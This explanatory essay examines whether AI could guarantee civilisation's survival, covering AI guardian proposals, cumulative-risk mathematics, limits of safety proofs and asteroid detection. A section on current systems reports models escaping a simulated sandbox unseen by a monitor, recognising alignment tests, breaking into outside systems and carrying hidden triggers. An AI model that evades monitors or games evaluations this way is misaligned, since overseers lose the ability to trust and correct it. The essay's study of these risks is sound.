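# Can AI guarantee civilisation's survival? Total control, lock-in and resilience

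## What is to be protected, from what, and by what kind of system

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have studied how human civilisation might end and what could prevent it. Some have proposed that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence could protect civilisation by watching for every serious danger, natural or man-made, and stopping each one before it did irreparable harm. Critics reply that a machine with that much power would make its own mistakes permanent, or would itself be the catastrophe.

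*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, traces the idea that humans could die out through natural causes back only about two centuries. Most naturalists doubted that any species could die out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths and mastodons had vanished. Ideas for protection came soon after. Lord Byron reportedly mused that people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In the 1923 novel *Nordenholt's Million*, a plutocrat builds a refuge in Scotland after engineered bacteria ruin the food supply. The argument about AI still ranges between these two aims of preventing a disaster and surviving it.

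Whether AI could protect people from catastrophe is a separate question from how people can protect themselves from AI. Proposals for an AI guardian tend to mix the two, because one of the guardian's main jobs is usually to stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

### Four meanings of survival

Survival of the species means that *Homo sapiens* continues to exist. Civilisation means the cities, trade, science and large-scale cooperation that let billions of people live at once. Machines could in principle keep it going without any people. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a "Cosmist" view, discussed by Hugo de Garis, that nobody need regret this outcome if the machines were more intelligent than humans and perhaps more ethical. Most people would regret it greatly, but an AI instructed only to preserve "civilisation" could do so on a planet with no humans left.

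Humans could also outlast civilisation. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office, describes Tonn and Stiefel's phased model of extinction. A trigger event wrecks food and health systems. Civilisation and its technology then collapse, and the remaining people live in scattered enclaves. In the last phase, the enclaves face natural disasters to which they cannot adapt. If the sequence stops before that phase, humans survive without civilisation.

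Particular institutions are narrower still. Civilisation survived when the League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946 and the United Nations replaced it. The distinction is easy to see in that case, but governments will commission any real protective system, and a government has a strong incentive to treat its own survival as everyone's.

The remaining sense is humanity's ability to choose its future. Humanity and its infrastructure would survive under a permanent worldwide tyranny, but nobody could ever change course. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Sundaram and Mani adopt a working definition of existential risk that covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of society, so a stable tyranny seems to fall outside it. They also quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term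 potential, which includes such a tyranny. An early typology by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", includes it too. Sudden extinction is one of his four outcomes; in another, which he called a "crunch", human life continues but its further development stops for good.

Ord's broader sense of existential catastrophe is the right one for judging an AI guardian. It covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, including through permanent tyranny. Under the narrower sense, a guardian that enslaved everyone but kept civilisation running would count as a success.

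Global catastrophe is a broader category than existential catastrophe. It covers any event that does severe harm to civilisation worldwide, whether or not civilisation can recover. Researchers disagree about how severe the harm must be. Sundaram and Mani report a common threshold of a tenth of the world's population killed and a stricter one of a quarter, both fairly arbitrary. The 1918 influenza pandemic falls below both, since even the highest estimate of 100 million deaths amounts to 5.4% of the people then alive. A system could therefore prevent every existential catastrophe, as promised, and still allow events worse than anything in living memory.

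### Natural and social hazards

Natural hazards, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions, solar storms and diseases that evolve in the wild, arise without human action. Social hazards come from what people do. Some are deliberate, such as nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. Others are accidents, or the combined effect of many ordinary decisions, as with climate change. AI that escapes its makers' control is also a social hazard, because people have to build it.

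Most estimates attribute nearly all the risk to social hazards. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with about one in ten from AI whose goals diverge from human ones and about one in thirty from engineered pandemics. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, and Sundaram and Mani report the criticism that they rest too little on the available evidence. If they are even roughly right, a guardian that protected perfectly against every asteroid and volcano would remove only a very small part of the danger.

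Many disasters, such as famine, have both natural and human causes. A drought or a cloud of volcanic ash can ruin a harvest, but whether people starve also depends on grain stocks, prices, roads and whether governments let food cross their borders. Human action could also start a famine, since soot from fires lit in a nuclear war could block sunlight and make crops fail. Disaster researchers express this by treating risk as the product of hazard and vulnerability. Mani and colleagues applied the idea to volcanoes in 2021 and found some close to clusters of shipping lanes, submarine cables and other vital systems. An eruption there might do worldwide harm even if it were not giant.

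An AI guarding against famine would have to deal with the decisions of ministers and grain traders as well as the weather. This makes the job much larger, and the AI would start to take on the work of government.

### What the system does, and how much authority it has

An AI decision system senses, forecasts, chooses and acts (or directs others to act), with AI carrying out most of these steps. In flood protection, for instance, it would read river gauges and satellite images, predict the water level two days ahead, compare opening a spillway with evacuating a town, and then open the gates or send the order. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. For example, the system could forecast a flood accurately but choose the wrong response because it has learnt to prioritise the dam over the town.

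How dangerous such a system is depends heavily on its authority, which comes in three degrees:

- **Advice.** The system recommends and a person decides.
- **Automatic action in one domain.** The system acts without asking, but only within a boundary, and somebody outside can switch it off.
- **Final authority over everything.** Its decisions reach every domain, and no person or institution can overrule them.

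*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contrasts an AI whose authority is limited to running a city's traffic with one that acts as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. The operating system has final authority over everything, which comes close to total control. Under total control, one authority can observe and stop any action that could cause catastrophe, and nobody can stop that authority.

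An AI system's authority is separate from its intelligence. A very intelligent system can be limited to giving advice, while a much less intelligent one can control a missile battery. A system's real authority can also differ from its formal authority. An AI that formally only advises a minister is in practice making the decisions if the minister has followed its advice four hundred times in a row and no longer has staff who could check it.

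As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, planning and carrying out long series of steps alone or in teams. They regularly complete programming jobs that would take an expert a day or longer. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, they find and exploit weaknesses in software, and they do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Developers can still only imperfectly check what goals a model has learnt or monitor what it does. Nearly all current uses are advice or automatic action within a domain, and no AI has final authority over a country or the world.

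### The AI guardian, from Sysop to nanny

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, as a design study for an AI that would remain benevolent while improving itself far past the human level. Near the end he guessed that such an AI would probably use its power to become a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a single underlying operating system for the solar system and later for all of human space. People could do as they liked with their own share of matter, but if they tried, say, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the action would fail.

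He considers what would happen if many superintelligent AIs each ruled a separate territory. If attack beats defence at the limits of technology, sooner or later one of the AIs will turn aggressor and take over everything it can reach. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence beats attack, a cruel ruler could create and torture any number of minds, and no one could get through its defences to stop it. He argues that a Sysop underneath all the territories would prevent both outcomes.

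Invented numbers can illustrate the card argument. If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the rest, a hundred of them give a 63% chance of at least one aggressor. A single Sysop is one draw, with a 1% chance. The risk of an aggressor is much lower with a Sysop, but a bad Sysop would meet no resistance, whereas an aggressor among a hundred AIs may be resisted by the other ninety-nine. The argument also assumes that a good Sysop stays good, so that the draw happens only once.

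Yudkowsky came about as near as anyone to claiming a guarantee when he wrote that a Sysop "would obviate problems entirely". He was more careful about whether to have one, and held that the programmers should not decide. If it proved true that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that relying on just one is unsafe, a benevolent AI would have to favour many independent civilisations instead. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the AI's aim to roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He joked that the text would not be badly out of date until late June, then added that it had taken two days. Such quick revision is healthy in a young research field, but it would be less so in the instructions for a system that nobody could afterwards overrule.

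The general concept comes from Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code so widely shared and enforced that it coordinated everyone's behaviour. A singleton therefore need not have total control, since a world republic might be secure against every rival even if its government did not know what was happening in a basement laboratory.

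According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant can safely leave. The danger is that if the singleton is bad, the whole civilisation is bad. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. A singleton removes these remedies, although Bostrom allows that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself. He adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent challenges from within.

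Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted something more modest and temporary. His "AI Nanny" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which machines far beyond human intelligence transform the world unpredictably, while humanity worked out how to manage it. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its mission, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. Within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than to humans.

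He set out five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As it advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less skill and money.
3. Humans will be less and less able to monitor the technology and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable.

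The fifth premise is a value judgement and the rest are empirical. The fourth matters most, since a nanny can't provide extra time if it is as hard to build as the thing it is meant to delay. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made much the same objection, suggesting that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI first. Goertzel answered a similar complaint by saying that the really hard part is keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement, which a nanny doesn't have to do. He expected machines with explicit goals to arrive first, and conceded that building a nanny might be harder with a system whose inner workings its designers understood poorly. The leading models of 2026 are of this second kind, so his fourth premise looks weaker now than it did in 2011.

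Goertzel never promised safety, writing instead that the test was whether the AI nanny would be better than the alternatives. He also soon relaxed its time limit. His 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* allows for a nanny that either delays the Singularity or prevents it forever.

Later work addressed the two halves of this problem separately. In 2019 Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technologies would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless preventive policing and global governance became far stronger. Other writers examined lock-in, the possibility that an AI-run order could preserve its founding values and errors for as long as it lasted.

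The main positions today come from these arguments. Some writers hold that control is necessary, because certain weapons may become so cheap and destructive that only an authority able to see and stop every attempt to use them could keep civilisation going. Others think control is itself the danger, because an authority that nobody can stop or correct may be mistaken, malign or captured. Advocates of resilience would put the capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and recover first, arguing that nobody can list every hazard in advance. A fourth group would accept strict control over only a few exceptionally dangerous capabilities and rely on resilience for the rest.

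## What a guarantee of survival would require

A promise that AI could guarantee civilisation's survival can mean three things. It can mean that the probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. It can mean that AI would reduce the hazard rate (the probability that catastrophe strikes in a given period, if it has not struck before) to a very low level and keep it there. Or it can mean that somebody has proved mathematically that the system prevents catastrophe, as long as the world behaves as a particular model describes. People can easily confuse these meanings. For example, an engineer might prove something within a model, a manager might report the proof as a very low hazard rate, and a minister might then present that rate as a certainty.

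Nobody could show that an AI guardian's failure rate was zero, because it would run on machines that can break and its designers would rely on physics that may be incomplete. The remaining questions are how low the rate would have to be, for how long, and how anyone could tell that a system had achieved it.

### Survival as a product

Take the century as the period and write r_t for the hazard rate in century t. To get through N centuries, civilisation has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on, which gives

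S(N) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_N)

The formula does not require the centuries to be independent, because each rate is conditional on survival up to that point. When the rates are small, S(N) is close to e raised to the power −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N), so the chance of survival depends on the total of the rates. That chance falls towards zero if the total grows without limit, but some chance of surviving for ever remains if the total converges and no single century is certain to be fatal.

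| Hazard rate per century | Survival over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, constant | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | practically nil |
| 1 in 100, constant | 90% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000, constant | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a million, constant | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, 1 in 8 and so on | 33% | 5% | 0.05% |

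If civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each century, it is very likely to last a thousand years but has only a 37% chance of lasting a million. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the risk has to be about one in a million per century. Even at that rate, its chance of lasting a billion years is about one in 22,000.

In the last two rows, the risk starts at 1 in 6 and falls for ever, but the results are opposite. Halving works because 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … adds up to only 1/3. The series 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + … has no finite sum, even though the rate is down to about 1 in 10,000 by the end of the million years. If the risk falls too slowly, catastrophe can therefore be nearly certain even though the risk never stops falling.

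Even if the risk halves every century, civilisation faces most of it early. It has an 83% chance of surviving the first century and a 73% chance of surviving the first three, and the figure barely falls after that. A guardian that started at the end of the first century and never failed could not raise the overall chance of survival above 83%.

### Existential security and the time of perils

The starting rate of 1 in 6 is Ord's 2020 estimate for the coming century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) quotes it beside a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, where the median answer was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. The survey figure is higher even though it counts only extinction. Both figures are judgements. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the chance of survival falls below half within four centuries.

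Ord's proposed solution is existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. This would not guarantee survival, since some risk would remain each year. Even a low annual risk accumulates over time, so a lasting chance of survival requires the annual risk to keep falling.

Anyone who expects existential security has to believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period when existential risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad considers this assumption questionable. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for trying to reduce it.

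Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and each century civilisation survives is worth the same. Eliminating this century's risk then adds only one century to civilisation's expected future, because all the later risks remain. If the risk is 20% per century, the round figure that Thorstad uses, the expected future grows from four centuries to five. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected future grows from 999 centuries to 1,000.

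So a guardian that prevents one disaster, or that keeps watch for two hundred years as Goertzel's nanny would, achieves little unless the risk stays low afterwards. How soon and how far the risk falls both matter a great deal. If it is 20% per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that, civilisation has a 64% chance of surviving the first two centuries and can then expect to last about 100 million years. If the 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries, the chance of surviving them is about 1%. If it lasts for two centuries but then falls only to 1% per century, a civilisation that survives those two centuries can expect to last about 10,000 more years.

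Thorstad has also criticised the calculations made by advocates of existential risk reduction. A forum *Summary* of his *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* lists the handling of cumulative risk as the first mistake. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk must average less than about two in a million per century. A tiny reduction in the total risk over humanity's whole future is therefore a less modest aim than it looks.

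One proposal is that the rate might fall because richer societies will spend more on safety. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* explains that in a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. An exponential fall gives a finite sum, but the commenter says it is one of the model's driving assumptions, so the model can't be evidence that it will happen. Research also creates new hazards, which was Goertzel's second premise.

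An AI guardian could also end the time of perils, but only if it removed more risk than it added in every century it ran. Anyone who expects the perils to end because a guardian will arrive can't use that expectation as evidence that the guardian would work.

### What a clean record can establish

If a guardian existed and had a failure rate of r per period, the chance that it would go n periods without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. Supporting a rate of one in a million per century from its record alone would therefore take three million centuries, or 300 million years, without a failure. One century without a failure would rule out only rates above 95% per century. Counting that century as a hundred years doesn't help, because the resulting bound of about 3%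 per year compounds to the same 95% per century.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which is the longest relevant record. This implies an extinction rate of at most about 1 in 1,000 per century, but only from natural hazards.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and the 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. The paper's caveat is more important. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the test miles are no longer a guide to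 the car's failure rate. Conditions would also change around an AI guarding civilisation, and some of the people changing them would be looking for ways to defeat it.

A record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search suggests that those four incidents were the worst, but the first search had also seemed complete.

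Small failures are more informative because they happen more often. If a theory predicts how often a guardian will let through both minor and catastrophic outbreaks, errors in its predictions about minor ones can show up within a few years. Inferring the rate of catastrophic outbreaks from the rate of minor ones still depends on the theory.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Since observation cannot establish a rate of one in a million per century, the figure has to come from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from the fact that arguments can be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that people care about is

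P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure. That added risk would remain even if the report found catastrophe impossible.

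The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake can kill. The flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, the designers understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

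Their main test case is particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists put the chance that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The safety case did have a flaw, because it relied on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars, but nobody would be around to observe a planet where they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)*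 records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, later put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of error in any argument about the physical world.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise a near-zero estimate much more than it can lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. They accept that this reasoning applies to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

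The weak point is P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which "Probing the Improbable" concedes nobody really knows. A mistake in a collider's safety paper does not make disaster likely, but a mistake in the safety argument for a guardian that can stop anything, anywhere, is more dangerous because the guardian would have the means to do the damage.

It helps to have several independent arguments for safety. The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had three, and all of them would have to fail before there was any danger. First, any black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and then the fact that cosmic rays have done no harm would show that they were safe. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly swallow the Earth would also have destroyed dense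 stars that astronomers can still see.

A guardian poses a further difficulty because a flaw in its safety argument would raise the risk in every century at once. Suppose the hazard rate is one in a million per century if the argument is sound and one in 100 if it is not, and that the designers are rightly 99% confident in the argument. The chance of lasting a million years is then 99% of 99%, or about 98%, because civilisation would almost certainly not last that long if the argument were unsound. A 99% guarantee therefore needs well over 99% confidence in the argument, unless somebody can find and repair any flaw in time.

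### What a formal proof can add

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to offer more than test results. They define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and issues a certificate that others can audit. For the flood controller in the previous section, the world model would be equations for the river, the gates and the town. The specification might require the chance of water reaching the streets to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the verifier would try to prove that the controller meets this limit. The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power grows.

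Dalrymple and colleagues make a good case against relying on tests alone. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could plant a hidden trigger that no tester could feasibly find. Tests also can't easily rule out that a system behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

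But bridge builders can measure steel and estimate loads. A guardian's world model would have to cover politics, rival AI systems and inventions that do not exist yet, because the definition requires it to include every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming a wider range of outcomes than is likely, to be cautious, and using many models instead of one. But a model that is too cautious includes so many possible disasters that the verifier can approve only a system that does almost nothing.

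The specification is also hard to write. The rule "Never act in a way that harms a human" requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Theorists have proposed some, but there is no general solution. The rule would also protect people only from the AI, so a system that did nothing to stop an asteroid strike might still satisfy it. An AI meant to guarantee civilisation's survival would need a specification that covers everything anyone or anything else might do.

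Proofs about the physical world are less secure than proofs in mathematics because they rely on assumptions that can turn out to be false. When AI systems proved long-open conjectures in 2026, computers checked each step in languages such as Lean. These results are about as secure as human knowledge gets, because mathematicians choose their axioms. Once the checker accepts a proof, the remaining doubts are whether the formal statement matches the conjecture people had in mind and whether the checker has a bug. A proof about a river, by contrast, might assume that the water gauges are accurate, and it guarantees nothing if debris blocks one of them.

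Computer programs lie somewhere in between. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are making it feasible to formally verify software on a much larger scale, so a guardian could run on code that provably meets its specification. Of the three kinds of error that Ord and colleagues distinguish, proof can nearly eliminate errors of calculation, but errors in the model and the theory remain.

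A result in computer science may seem to rule out even that much. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that strict containment would require simulating a program that can run every other program, on input as complex as the state of the world, which is impossible in theory as well as in practice. The argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people, it could also solve Turing's problem. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. That program would cause harm exactly when the calculation stops, so checking it for harm would show whether the calculation stops. Since no program can always determine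 that, the checker cannot exist.

This rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but programmers can still prove things about a particular program, and they often prove that one stops. A checker can also reject any program it fails to prove safe, though it will then reject many harmless ones. Builders could then restrict themselves to designs simple enough to analyse. The leading models of 2026 are huge networks that learnt their behaviour from data, and they are far from simple enough.

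### How far anyone can vouch for today's systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the kind of safety argument that a guardian would need, but on a far smaller scale. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) as low. One of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present in all circumstances without the company knowing. Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, but two of the four on their own make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining the four is reasonable as long as they fail independently. However, the company acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several of the four at once. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*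 (2026), notes that the company's previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in one of its chemical and biological safeguards for eleven months.

In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had a right of veto, which it did not use. A guardian would need to be much more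 capable than these models, so the main reason for thinking them safe would not apply to it.

Outsiders often cannot check the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

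If developers cannot prove that a system is safe, they can monitor it and intervene, but this is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before release, stated on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The usual safeguard is a second AI that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected in May.

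Some of the figures here come from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The institute also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor looked only at their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. In another test, the UK AISI found that a pre-release version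 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so a clean result from such a test is weak evidence about behaviour outside it.

Researchers could in principle avoid these problems by reading a model's internal workings directly. For years Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, which would have been the closest thing to a blueprint for a verifier. That has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text looks more promising. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

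## Natural catastrophes: detection, prevention and survival

Natural hazards should be the easiest for an AI guardian to handle, because asteroids and volcanoes do not adapt to efforts to detect them. Natural hazards are also much less likely to end humanity than their prominence in films suggests.

### How rare natural extinction is

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to put an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. Nobody can measure that rate directly, since humans have never gone extinct. The survival record covers every natural hazard, including undiscovered ones that adding up the known hazards would leave out.

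Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, their chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year (about 1 in 870 per century), their chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that as well. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 per year. This longer record is weaker evidence about *Homo sapiens*, though, because other species of *Homo* died out in that time.

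Humanity's long past might reflect luck rather than safety, because only species that survive can look back at their own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its history. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and that science typically takes a million years to develop. Nearly every such species dies out first. The few that do develop science must have done so unusually fast, so they look back on a past of about 1,000 years. Humans look back on 200,000 years, which is strong evidence against an extinction rate that high. In the simplest model, correcting for survivorship less than doubles the bounds on the extinction rate, however slowly science tends to develop.

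The correction becomes large only if science takes a long and almost fixed time to develop, so that no species can develop it early by luck. If it always took 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, and could learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, which suggests that the timing varied.

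The geological record offers a check that depends less on human survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these estimates:

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years |
| Impact of an asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km of material | 17,000 years or 1.1 million years (two estimates) |
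| Flood basalt (lava covering a vast region) | 32 million years |
| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million years |

If supereruptions occur every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about a dozen. The worst of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the whole range of environments people inhabit and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

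The bound applies only to extinction, so it allows for natural disasters that kill a billion people. It also covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Modern life has made some natural hazards worse, and a small asteroid exploding over a nuclear-armed country could look like an attack.

### Asteroids and comets

Astronomers can give decades of warning of an asteroid impact, provided they have already found the asteroid. *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026) reported in September that the catalogue of near-Earth asteroids had reached 40,000. *China is building early warning system to spot Earth-smashing asteroids* (Lin, 2026) reports that scientists believe they have detected the vast majority of those over 1 km wide, but that most under 140 metres remain undiscovered.

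The search for asteroids has already lowered the estimated risk of an impact, without the need to deflect any. Ord puts the chance of being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% they haven't found.

AI helps astronomers find more in telescope images. *Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys* (2026) describes a neural network that found 50% more asteroids than an older program in simulated images from the Euclid space telescope, including fainter and slower ones. The paper also reports a purity of 44% for a blind machine-learning search, which means that more than half the detections were false and someone had to remove them. *Discovery of activity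 on Main Belt Asteroid 6993 (1995 BJ4)* (2026) describes a network that ranked 63,974 images from a single night, more than an astronomer would want to look through. Its ten most promising images included one of a harmless asteroid that had begun to behave like a comet.

Software cannot find an asteroid that no telescope has photographed. Jones (2026), in *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*, reports that asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun have long been a blind spot, and that China's planned system includes spacecraft to watch for them. Comets from the outer solar system are harder still to guard against. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, expected only a few months' warning of one and thought civilisation could not then afford an adequate defence.

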